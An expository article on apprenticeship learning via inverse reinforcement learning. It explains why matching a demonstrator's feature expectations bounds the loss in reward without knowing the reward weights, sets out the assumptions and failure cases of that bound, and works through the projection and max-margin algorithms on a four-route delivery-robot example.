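# When Matching a Demonstrator's Features Makes the Unknown Reward Weights Irrelevant, and When It Does Not

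## What can demonstrations tell a learner about a reward made of weighted features?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone performing it. Engineers use it where a task is easier to demonstrate than to score, and driving is the usual example. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of what a driver trades off, including distance from other cars, the curb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng note that they can both drive, but neither could say with confidence how much each item should count. Their method therefore assumes that the program knows the list of items but not their weights.

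Many sets of reward weights usually fit the same demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind often do not narrow them down. Whether this matters depends on what the learner has to do afterwards. A short piece of algebra shows that for some purposes it does not matter at all.

### Values, features and feature expectations

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action in each state), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R that assigns a number to each state. The transition probabilities are also called the dynamics, and an MDP without its reward is called an environment. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

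The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of the first three steps adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The value of a policy, V(π), is the average discounted total reward from following it.

Given a reward, reinforcement learning algorithms search for the policy with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to treat this problem thoroughly for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

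Apprenticeship learning in Abbeel and Ng's form adds an assumption about the reward. Each state s has a short list of known numerical descriptions, its features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them: R(s) = w·φ(s), where the dot means "multiply each weight by its feature and add up". The vector w holds the unknown reward weights. Features may also describe a state together with an action, which changes nothing in what follows. The value of a policy then takes three lines, in which E stands for the average over random runs and the sums start at t = 0:

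V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π ]

= w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π)

The second line substitutes the definition of the reward. The third moves w outside the average, which is valid because the weights are the same at every step and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The remaining factor, μ(π), is the vector of feature expectations, which lists the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average.

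So the reward a policy earns depends on only a handful of numbers, however large the environment is. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, to learn taxi drivers' route preferences. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Two routes with the same 22 counts earn the same reward in this model, whichever streets they use.

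A policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, describes the policy in more detail than μ does. Multiplying each pair's features by its number of visits and summing over all pairs gives μ. Policies that visit quite different state-action pairs can have the same μ. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect of using feature totals, because the totals don't determine which of many policies a learner should pick. But policies with the same μ earn the same expected reward as long as the reward really is a weighted sum of those features.

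Demonstrations give a direct estimate of the expert's μ. ("Expert" is the literature's word for the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng say it may help to imagine an optimal one, but their results do not require it.) The learner computes the discounted feature totals of each recorded run and averages them over the runs, without needing to know the reward. Since runs must end in practice, Abbeel and Ng cut them off at a length beyond which discounting makes the remainder negligible. With enough recordings, the estimate comes as close to the true μ as desired, but more recordings do not give the same guarantee for the weights.

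### A delivery robot with four routes

A small example shows how much uncertainty about the weights can remain after demonstrations. A delivery robot can take four routes from a depot to its customer. Each route has three features: the minutes it saves compared with the ordinary road, the metres of grass it crosses, and the metres of ice it crosses. Choosing a route is a single action at the depot, after which the episode ends, so discounting has no effect and the feature expectations of "always take route B" are B's totals.

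| Route | Minutes saved | Metres of grass | Metres of ice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 − 2g |
| C | 9 | 6 | 0 | 9 − 6g |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 − 2g |

D has the same totals as B but follows different streets. The weights are (1, −g, i). The weight of 1 makes a saved minute the unit of reward, g is the number of minutes the expert would give up to avoid a metre of grass, and i is the weight on a metre of ice, which may be negative, zero or positive. The learner knows the table but not g or i.

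For some weeks a human operator steers the robot and always takes B. If the operator is optimal, B must do at least as well as A, so 8 − 2g ≥ 6, which gives g ≤ 1. B must also do at least as well as C, so 8 − 2g ≥ 9 − 6g, which gives g ≥ 0.25. D ties with B for every g, so it adds no constraint. Always taking B is therefore optimal exactly when g lies between 0.25 and 1. The deliveries give no information about i, because no route crosses ice.

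The same result is visible in a plot with minutes saved on the horizontal axis and metres of grass on the vertical one. A is at (6, 0), B at (8, 2) and C at (9, 6). They form a thin triangle, with B sticking out to the lower right, where routes are fast and spare the grass. Points inside the triangle are the feature expectations of mixed policies. A mixed policy draws one of several policies at the start of an episode and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are the average of those policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each. For instance, tossing a fair coin between A and C gives (7.5, 3).

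Points of equal reward lie on straight lines with slope 1/g, and reward rises towards the lower right. B is the best point of the triangle when the rest of the triangle lies to the upper left of the line of equal reward through B. The side from A to B has a slope of 1 metre of grass per minute, and the side from B to C has a slope of 4. B is therefore best when 1/g is between 1 and 4, which again puts g between 0.25 and 1. At either end, the line runs along a side, and B ties with A (at g = 1) or with C (at g = 0.25). Ice would be a third axis, at right angles to the page. The triangle lies flat on the page, so the weight on ice doesn't affect which point is best.

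### Why the weights stay open

The robot's two inequalities are a special case of a theorem by Ng and Russell. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as follows: a policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those that result from taking action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of starting in each state and following π. Under the condition, taking a once and then following π is never better than following π throughout. These constraints are linear in R, so the rewards consistent with the observed behaviour form a region with flat sides. A learner that knows the environment can compute that region, but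 the theorem does not single out one reward within it.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell identify the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. In the extreme case, every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, so no demonstration can exclude that reward. Demonstrations also cannot determine the scale of the weights, because doubling all of them doubles the value of every policy without changing how the policies rank. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents, and they add that a constant bonus in every state makes no difference either.

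In the robot example, fixing the weight on minutes at 1 removed the ambiguity of scale and ruled out the zero reward. If the weights on minutes and grass are instead w₁ and w₂, B is optimal when w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ + 4w₂ ≤ 0. These conditions describe a wedge with its tip at zero, in which w₁ is never negative. Setting w₁ = 1 cuts across the wedge and gives the interval for g. Ziebart and colleagues made a similar choice of unit when they reported what their taxi drivers disliked. They converted the learned costs of turns and road types into seconds, with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour.

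If the features always add up to the same number, adding the same amount to every weight gives every state the same constant bonus. One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments uses a grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region that equals 1 inside it and 0 outside. Every cell belongs to exactly one region, so adding 0.1 to all 64 weights adds 0.1 to the reward of every cell. With their discount factor of 0.99, this raises the value of every policy by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

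The robot's ice weight, i, is an even simpler case because the ice feature has the same total under every available policy. A harmless direction is a change to the weights that alters no comparison between policies in a given environment. Changing i is therefore harmless for the four routes.

Changing g within its interval can change how the other routes rank, although B stays best throughout. At g = 0.3 route C earns 7.2 and beats A, which earns 6. At g = 0.8 route C earns 4.2 and loses to A. This doesn't matter to someone who only ever needs the best of the four routes, but it does to a robot that finds B and D closed and must choose between A and C. This second kind of ambiguity comes from too little evidence, and Amin and Singh separate it from the zero reward and changes of unit, which they regard as superficial. Watching the operator choose among other routes could in principle provide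 evidence about g, but watching a thousand more deliveries by B would not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch make the general point that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

In larger environments the region of possible rewards is even wider, because the learner usually sees trajectories (sequences of visited states and actions) and not the whole policy. The learner does not know what the expert would have done in states that no trajectory reached, so a reward is consistent with the demonstrations if at least one choice of actions in those states makes the expert's whole policy optimal.

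AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring a reward from behaviour always requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward. According to the article, most algorithms use one of three models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality (better actions are exponentially more likely), or causal entropy maximisation, which is related to Boltzmann rationality and keeps behaviour as random as the demonstrations allow.

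The interval from 0.25 to 1 follows from assuming that the operator always takes the best route. If the learner instead assumes that each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, the observed frequencies of A, B and C would determine a single value of g. An operator with g = 0.5, for example, would take B about 2.7 times as often as A. But if the operator sometimes takes A out of habit, the learner would infer the wrong g. Neither assumption lets the learner determine the ice weight.

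### Copying the expert, knowing the weights, acting well elsewhere

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learner's designer wants to achieve. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into methods that replicate behaviour directly and methods that learn the hidden objective behind it. The second group needs dividing further here, because people recover an objective for different reasons.

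Some people only want a robot that does as well as the operator on the same four routes. That robot can take B or D and earn exactly what the operator earns for any g and i. More generally, because V = w·μ, a learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's earns a reward close to the expert's for any weights of bounded size. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, and their guarantee does not require it to.

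Others want to know the weights themselves. Amin and Singh give the examples of a psychologist who studies what motivates a mouse and a marketer who wants to know what visitors to a website value. Knowing only that g is between 0.25 and 1 partly answers their question, and leaving i unknown doesn't answer it at all, even if the robot delivers parcels well.

The remaining use of a learned reward is to act well somewhere else, and for many engineers this is the reason to learn one. Abbeel and Ng cite the founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a more limited claim. An agent that shares the demonstrator's environment and goals can use the learned reward unchanged, and the reward is still a useful basis for an agent that differs mildly, for example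 by facing additional states.

Suppose that another district offers the robot only two routes, one with totals (7, 0, 0) and one with (9, 4, 0). The first earns 7 and the second earns 9 − 4g, so the second is better when g is below 0.5 and worse when g is above 0.5. The operator's deliveries are consistent with both cases, so they don't settle which route is better. If one of the new routes crosses ice, the deliveries don't even show whether i is positive or negative. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this situation, in which rewards that explain the same behaviour may lead to different policies in a new setting. Without additional information, the learner then needs a further criterion for choosing which policy to deploy.

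## Why does matching the expert's features make the exact weights irrelevant, and what does this assume?

A robot that stays in the old district, on the operator's four routes, needs no such criterion, because it can match the operator's feature totals without knowing the weights. Abbeel and Ng prove in four lines of algebra that this works. The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

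### From matched features to matched reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the learner knows the environment and the features, and that the expert demonstrates in this same environment but need not be optimal. Each feature lies between 0 and 1 in every state, and the absolute values of the unknown weights add up to at most 1, so the reward of any state lies between −1 and 1.

The learner looks for a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Distance here is the ordinary length of the difference, ‖x‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For any such policy,

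|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E|

= |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first line of the proof applies V = w·μ to both policies, which is valid because they have the same environment and reward. The proof then collects terms and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The last step holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1.

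The learner chooses π̃ without knowing w, and the bound holds for every permitted w. If the match is exact, the reward difference is zero for weights of any size. If a gap d = μ(π̃) − μ_E remains, the reward difference is w·d. The worst weight vector of length 1 points directly opposite d and makes the learner's reward exactly ‖d‖₂ lower than the expert's, so the bound can't be improved without more information about w. Conversely, a policy whose reward is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector of length up to 1 must have feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

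In the robot example the operator always takes B, so μ_E = (8, 2, 0). A learner that takes D has a gap of zero. Suppose another learner takes B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. Its gap is a tenth of the difference between C and B, d = (0.1, 0.4, 0), with length 0.41. Its reward differs from the operator's by 0.1 − 0.4g, so it loses nothing at g = 0.25 and 0.3 at g = 1. The weight on ice doesn't affect this difference because neither policy crosses any ice. The inequality uses the whole length of w, however, so a large weight on a feature on which the policies match loosens the bound without changing the actual loss. With an ice weight of −50 and g = 1, the bound allows a loss of 20.6, but the actual loss is still 0.3.

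Estimating μ_E from recordings adds error, so Abbeel and Ng split the tolerance. If the estimate is within ε/2 of the true value and the learner's feature expectations are within ε/2 of the estimate, then the learner's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's.

This argument is still standard. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents it almost unchanged, except that it describes the expert as optimal and requires a match from every starting state. The bound on the average reward needs neither condition, though matching from every starting state is useful for another reason.

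### Near the expert, and near the best

The inequality compares the learner with the expert. A comparison with the best available policy takes one more step. Write V* for the value of the best policy under the true weights, and split the learner's regret in two:

V* − V(π̃) = [V* − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π̃)] ≤ [V* − V(π_E)] + ‖w‖₂ε

The learner's regret is at most the expert's regret plus the matching error. When that error is small, the learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert under every weight vector of bounded size, but it is near-optimal only under weights for which the expert is near-optimal.

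Take g = 3, outside the interval in which B is the best route. B now earns 8 − 6 = 2, A earns 6, and C earns −9. An operator who takes B earns 4 less per delivery than they would on A, and so does a learner that matches B perfectly. The recordings can't reveal this loss, because they would look the same at g = 0.5, where B earns 7 and is the best of the four routes. Only the assumption that the operator is optimal rules out g = 3, and feature matching does not use that assumption.

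Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the bound has two sides, so the learner will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". They tested this in a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove at the slowest speed and tried to hit cars and go off the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm, one of Abbeel and Ng's two feature-matching methods, produced a driver with the same speed and the same two rates. Another demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, and both it and its copy had 1.1 collisions per second.

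Abbeel and Ng present the same property as a success. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, including one whose aim was to hit as many other cars as possible. In that style the collision feature averaged 0.1167 for the demonstrator and 0.1332 for the learned policy. The lanes matched less closely, with the demonstrator spending 0.4667 of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 0.3196. The effect of this gap of about 0.15 on the true reward depends on the weight the demonstrator placed on the middle lane. Nobody had written that weight down, so Abbeel and Ng could not report the loss in true reward and judged the imitation by eye.

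Feature matching allows the learner to choose either B or D, and the difference matters to anyone who judges imitation by behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu and Szepesvári (2012) try to recover the expert's policy. They score a learner by how far its action probabilities differ from the expert's, giving more weight to states the expert visits often. D fails completely by that score, although it meets Abbeel and Ng's standard perfectly.

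### How large the weights are, and in what units

The condition ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 limits how much reward a policy can lose from a given gap in one feature. It therefore does more than set the unit of reward, even though doubling all the weights changes no ranking. The mixed policy 0.9B + 0.1C is 0.3 behind the operator when g = 1. If the weight on a metre of grass is −100, the same policy gains 0.1 from the minutes it saves and loses 40 from an extra 0.4 metres of grass, which puts it 39.9 behind.

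An operator who disliked grass that much would never take B while route A was open, so choosing B over A sets an upper limit on g. If A is closed, only the lower limit remains, and a grass weight of −100 is then consistent with an optimal operator. Demonstrations put an upper limit on how bad something could be for the expert only when the expert accepts some of it in exchange for something else, so they set none for anything the expert always avoids. In the most careful of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles, the collision feature averaged 0.0000 for the demonstrator and 0.0001 for the learned policy. That match is excellent if a collision is about as bad as driving on the verge, but poor if it is a million times worse.

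Neu and Szepesvári turn this into an objection to the guarantee. Their example has two features with a weight of √2/2 each, so that the weight vector has length 1. The learner equals the expert on the second feature and falls short by ε on the first, where the expert's total is zero. Now multiply the two features by λ₁ and λ₂ and keep the weights as they are. The learner's value divided by the expert's becomes

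1 − (λ₁/λ₂) · ε/μ_E,₂

where μ_E,₂ is the expert's total of the second feature. With ε = 0.01 and μ_E,₂ = 1, the ratio is 0.99 when the two scales are equal and −9 when λ₁ is a thousand times λ₂. Neu and Szepesvári conclude that the guarantee holds only if the scaling in the algorithm agrees with the true one.

As a claim about the inequality, this is too strong. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 without dividing its weight by 1,000 changes the reward. In the original units, the first weight is now about 707, far above the permitted length of 1, and the inequality still holds with the larger length in place of 1. But the example does show that a tolerance such as ε = 0.01 means nothing until someone has chosen the units, and that choosing them amounts to a claim about how much each feature could matter.

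The same effect appears in the robot example with the reward held fixed. Suppose the learner accepts any policy whose gap is shorter than 0.5. With grass in metres, the mixed policy 0.9B + 0.1C has the gap (0.1, 0.4) and passes. With grass in centimetres, the same policy has the gap (0.1, 40) and fails. With grass in kilometres, a policy that takes C on 40% of deliveries has the gap (0.4, 0.0016) and passes, although it loses 1.2 per delivery at g = 1. The inequality is still valid in kilometres, but the grass weight is then −1,000, so it only limits this policy's loss to about 400. Only an exact match avoids this problem, because a gap of zero is zero in any units.

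Bounding each weight separately removes the inequality's dependence on units. If the designer can set a ceiling W_j on the size of each weight, the loss is at most the sum of W_j times |d_j| over all features j. Changing a feature's unit scales W_j and d_j by inverse factors, so their product stays the same. With ceilings of 1 on the weights for both minutes and grass, the mixed policy can lose at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The designer still has to know the order of magnitude of each weight, but not its exact value.

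Neu and Szepesvári also measured the effect of scale, on 10 × 10 grids with five randomly constructed features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. They multiplied the features by a random matrix, which keeps the true reward a weighted sum of the new features but changes all the distances. The error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm rose from 0.0473 to 0.0702, a small rise next to its spread of 0.1476 with the original features. The error of Neu and Szepesvári's own method, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy resembles the expert's, fell from 0.0051 to zero. The score counts every departure from the expert's actions as an error, even if it loses no reward. So the experiment shows that the max-margin algorithm's behaviour can depend on the scaling, but not how much reward this loses.

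### A reward that the listed features do not quite capture

The proof assumes that some weighted sum of the known features equals the true reward exactly. Suppose the best weighted sum misses by a residual e(s), so that R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), and the residual is never larger than ε_R in either direction. Syed and Schapire call ε_R the representation error of the features, and define it with the weights that make the worst miss as small as possible. The value of a policy then has an extra term:

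V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) | π ]

The extra term is at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ) in size. In the worst case it is positive for the expert and negative for the learner, so the two add up:

|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

With a residual of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.02/0.01 = 2. Syed and Schapire include the same term in the error bound for their own algorithm. Abbeel and Ng say only that performance degrades gracefully, with the learner worse than the expert by no more than O(‖ε‖∞), where ‖ε‖∞ is the largest residual. The two statements agree because O notation omits factors that don't depend on the residual. The omitted factor here is 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999.

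Whether a loss of 2 counts as graceful depends on what it is compared with. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, so the loss is 2% of the maximum. But if the policies the learner is choosing between differ in value by only one or two units, the loss can be as large as that difference or larger.

The gap reaches the full 2 only if the expert collects +0.01 at every step and the learner −0.01. This is unlikely if the residuals are unrelated to the expert's choices, because they would mostly cancel. But an expert who cares about something the designer left off the list will take it into account, and the learner won't. Suppose D runs past a school and the operator counts this as a penalty of 3. The table has no column for schools, so B and D still have the same totals. A learner that picks D matches the operator's totals exactly but loses 3 on every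 delivery. Choosing freely among matching policies is harmless when the list of features is complete, but it can lead to a worse policy when a feature is missing.

The obvious remedy is to use more features. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for each state-action pair, a weighted sum can express any reward. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure itself, so the learner has to visit every state-action pair as often as the expert did, and D and B no longer have the same feature expectations. This takes more data. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 128 × 128 cells and four actions, so it would need 65,536 features instead of the 64 regions they used. The number of demonstrations that suffices for their guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features, so it would rise more than a thousandfold. Consistent with this, the algorithm in their experiments learned from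 fewer demonstrations when they specified in advance which regions carried any reward.

A feature list can also be the right length but contain the wrong features. Neu and Szepesvári consider it unrealistic to assume that a designer knows features whose weighted sums include the true reward. To imitate imperfect features, they added random numbers to each feature, of up to half its maximum in either direction. The max-margin algorithm's error, again measured as disagreement with the expert's actions, was about five times as large as with the clean features, at 0.2473, while the error of their own method roughly tripled, to 0.0163. Results again varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.3007 for max-margin.

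### When averages are not enough

Even a complete list of features does not help if the reward is not a weighted sum of them. Suppose an operator always takes a fifth route, E, with totals (7.5, 3, 0). A learner that tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C has the same feature expectations, so under any linear reward both earn 7.5 − 3g on average.

Now suppose grass carries no penalty up to 5 metres, but more than 5 metres clogs the wheels and carries a penalty of 10. The operator never clogs the wheels and earns 7.5 on every delivery. The learner clogs them whenever the coin picks C, so it earns 9 − 10 = −1 on those deliveries and 6 when the coin picks A, an average of 2.5. The learner's feature expectations still match the operator's, but it earns 5 less per delivery.

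Feature-matching algorithms routinely produce such coin tosses, because Abbeel and Ng's method returns a set of policies and reaches the expert's totals by mixing them. Abbeel and Ng also let the designer inspect the policies and pick one. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the mix satisfies the guarantee by itself, because not every member of a mix can be worse than its average. But which one depends on the weights. Under a linear reward, A beats C when g is above 0.5 and loses to it when g is below, so picking the better route requires information about the weights that matching was supposed to make unnecessary.

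If the designer knows about the threshold, adding one feature fixes the example. This feature equals 1 when a route crosses more than 5 metres of grass, so it totals 0 for E and 0.5 for the coin toss. The two no longer match, and the reward is again a weighted sum of the features. The feature is easy to add here because each delivery is a single choice. Where the grass accumulates over many steps, the state must also include the number of metres crossed so far, or no feature of the state can express the threshold. Abbeel and Ng left methods for learning non-linear rewards as an open problem.

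A designer who does not know the threshold has to match more than averages. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the expert's advantage over the learner for an arbitrary reward function R of the outcome y as

Σ_y R(y) · (P_E(y) − P_π(y))

where P_E and P_π are the probabilities of each outcome under the expert and the learner. If R can be any function at all, this sum is zero for every R only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The coin toss puts probability one half on (6, 0, 0) and one half on (9, 6, 0), and the operator puts all of it on (7.5, 3, 0), so their outcomes don't overlap at all. Some imitation algorithms, such as the generative adversarial imitation learning of Ho and Ermon, do compare whole distributions. Matching feature expectations is a much lighter demand, and linearity is what makes it sufficient.

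### What the expert sees and the learner does not

An expert may also respond to something that the learner cannot observe. Suppose the grass on B is wet on half of all days. Each metre of dry grass lowers the reward by 0.5, and each metre of wet grass lowers it by 4. The operator can see whether the grass is wet, and takes B on dry days, earning 7, and A on wet days, earning 6, for an average of 6.5. The robot has no sensor for wet grass, and the recordings list only minutes, grass and ice. The operator's average totals are (7, 1, 0), and a robot that chooses A or B with equal probability each day reproduces them. But this robot crosses wet grass on a quarter of all days and earns 0 each time, so it averages 4.75, compared with the operator's 6.5.

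Bareinboim and colleagues study this problem with drone recordings of motorway traffic. A driver watches the tail light of the car in front, accelerates when that car is not braking, and holds back when it is. The drone footage doesn't show the tail light. In their simplified model, the front car brakes half of the time, the driver always reacts correctly, and the reward is α for a good distance and 0 otherwise, so the driver earns α every time.

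Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions directly. The driver accelerates half of the time, so the learner accelerates at random half of the time and earns 0.5α. Inverse reinforcement learning does no better. The driver chose the right action each time, so in the recordings a good distance follows every action. A learner that estimates the effects of actions from these recordings concludes that any policy keeps a good distance. It might then always accelerate, expecting to earn α but earning only 0.5α.

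The inequality still holds, because the learner's true feature expectation for a good distance is 0.5, the driver's is 1, and the loss is what that gap implies. The mistake is in the learner's estimate of its own feature expectation. Abbeel and Ng assume known dynamics, and with the correct dynamics the learner would calculate 0.5 for every policy that cannot see the light and find that no available policy matches the driver. A designer could then add a camera. Correct dynamics would not expose the wet-grass problem in the same way, because there the hidden circumstance is also missing from the listed features, and their totals match perfectly.

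Imitation can succeed even when some information is hidden from the learner. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning earns exactly the expert's reward, for any reward function, if no unobserved factor influences both the expert's actions and their consequences, and if the learner sees every recorded variable that the expert's actions respond to. They also give a weaker condition, which requires a diagram of which variables influence which. For each action, either the action stops affecting the outcome once the learner has taken over the later actions, or the variables the learner sees account for every link between the action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. For example, a driver's early choice of lane may depend on something the footage doesn't show. This does no harm if the later manoeuvres make up for that choice and depend only on things the footage shows.

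They tested the condition on 10,000 randomly generated models for each of four diagrams. In one diagram, the learner could not see a relevant variable in time for its first action but could correct the mistake with its second. Choosing the learner's inputs by the condition left an average gap to the expert's performance of 0.04%, compared with 0.27% for cloning based on the variables that the expert's actions directly depend on. In another diagram, where the condition implies that imitation is not possible in general, ordinary cloning left a gap of 0.19%. The average loss on these random models was small, but the loss can be much larger when the hidden variable determines which action is right, as in the tail-light example, where the learner loses half of the reward.

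### The same environment and the same starting points

Feature expectations are averages over the start distribution, so the guarantee holds only for learners with the same start distribution as the expert. Suppose two depots, East and West, each send out half of the deliveries and offer the same four routes. Out of habit, the operator takes B from East and A from West. A learner that takes A from East and B from West has the same average totals, (7, 1, 0), and so earns the same average reward for every g. If West then closes, the operator earns 8 − 2g per delivery, which is 7.4 at g = 0.3, while the learner earns 6.

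Gammelli and colleagues require a match from every starting state, which excludes this learner because its gap from East alone is (−2, −2, 0). A learner that meets this stricter requirement stays close to the expert whatever mix of starting states it later faces. Abbeel and Ng's weaker requirement, a match on average over the start distribution, gives a narrower guarantee. Syed and Schapire similarly note that an optimal policy in this setting only has to be optimal on average over the start distribution, not in every state. A policy that matches on average can do anything in states it never reaches from its usual starting points, since those states contribute nothing to its totals. If someone moves the robot to an unfamiliar street, the guarantee no longer covers what it does next.

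The dynamics have to stay the same as well. Both μ(π̃) and μ_E are totals in one environment, and two policies with equal totals there can have different totals once actions have different effects. Even the expert's own policy may then be the wrong one to copy, as Gammelli and colleagues observe for a learner whose body or capabilities differ from the expert's.

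## How does a learner match the features without knowing the weights?

As long as the environment stays the same, the learner only needs a policy whose feature expectations come close to μ_E. It knows the dynamics, so it can compute the feature expectations of any one policy, but there are too many policies to check them all. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells with four actions each, which gives 4^16,384 deterministic policies. Their algorithm makes up reward weights, computes the best policy for them with ordinary reinforcement learning, and adjusts the weights according to how that policy's feature expectations differ from the expert's. The made-up weights guide the search, and the method works even if they never resemble the expert's.

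### Two ways to choose the next weights

Abbeel and Ng describe two versions of this search. The max-margin algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps:

1. Among all weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one under which the expert beats the best policy found so far by the widest margin t.
2. If t is at most the tolerance ε, stop.
3. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 1.

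In symbols, step 1 computes

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾)

where μ⁽ʲ⁾ holds the feature expectations of the j-th policy in the collection.

When the algorithm stops, for every permitted weight vector, at least one policy in the collection does no more than ε worse than the expert. This holds for the true weights too, so a person can pick a suitable policy by hand after inspecting at most k + 1 of them, where k is the number of features. Without a person, the learner can compute the mixture of collected policies closest to μ_E and use that as its policy. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to this mixture.

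The projection algorithm replaces step 1 with a formula. It keeps a single running point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the gap w = μ_E − μ̄ as the next weight vector. After computing the optimal policy for w, with feature expectations μ_new, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_new and stops at the point closest to μ_E:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄), with α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖₂²

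The number α is also the new policy's probability in the mixture, and each earlier policy's probability is multiplied by 1 − α.

### An operator who tosses a coin

Suppose the robot's operator tosses a fair coin between A and C before each delivery, so that μ_E = (7.5, 3, 0). Nobody who values time and dislikes grass would do this, because B saves more minutes than the coin toss does on average and crosses less grass, so it earns 0.5 + g more. The coin toss is optimal only if the weights ignore both minutes and grass, or if they are a positive multiple of −2 for a saved minute and +1 for a metre of grass, which would mean that the operator dislikes saving time and enjoys driving on grass. Under the weights −2 and +1, A and C earn −12 each and B earns −14.

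Feature matching doesn't require such an explanation, but it does require a mixture of routes, because no single route has the totals (7.5, 3, 0). If the projection algorithm starts from A, the gap is (1.5, 3, 0), and the algorithm uses this gap as the reward weights. Under these weights A earns 9, B earns 18 and C earns 31.5, so the algorithm adds C. The midpoint of the line from A to C is μ_E, so the search ends after one round, and the result is a coin toss between A and C.

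If it starts from B, it takes much longer:

| Round | Weights on minutes and grass | Best route | Running point after the round | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.50, 1.00) | C | (8.21, 2.82) | 0.73 |
| 2 | (−0.71, 0.18) | A | (8.02, 2.59) | 0.66 |
| 3 | (−0.52, 0.41) | C | (8.09, 2.83) | 0.62 |
| 4 | (−0.59, 0.17) | A | (7.96, 2.66) | 0.58 |

The algorithm alternates between A and C, and B's share of the mixture shrinks only because their shares grow. After four rounds, B still has a probability of 64%. The distance falls to about 0.16 after 100 rounds and below 0.1 after about 275.

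The max-margin algorithm avoids this because it keeps every policy it has found and can reweight them. Starting from B, it adds C and then A, and the best mixture of the three is the exact coin toss. The margin is then zero, and no weight vector achieves a larger margin than the all-zero vector, under which every policy is optimal. A learner that kept only those zero weights would have learned nothing about how to choose a route. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the returned policies and their mixture, but not the weight vectors produced during the search.

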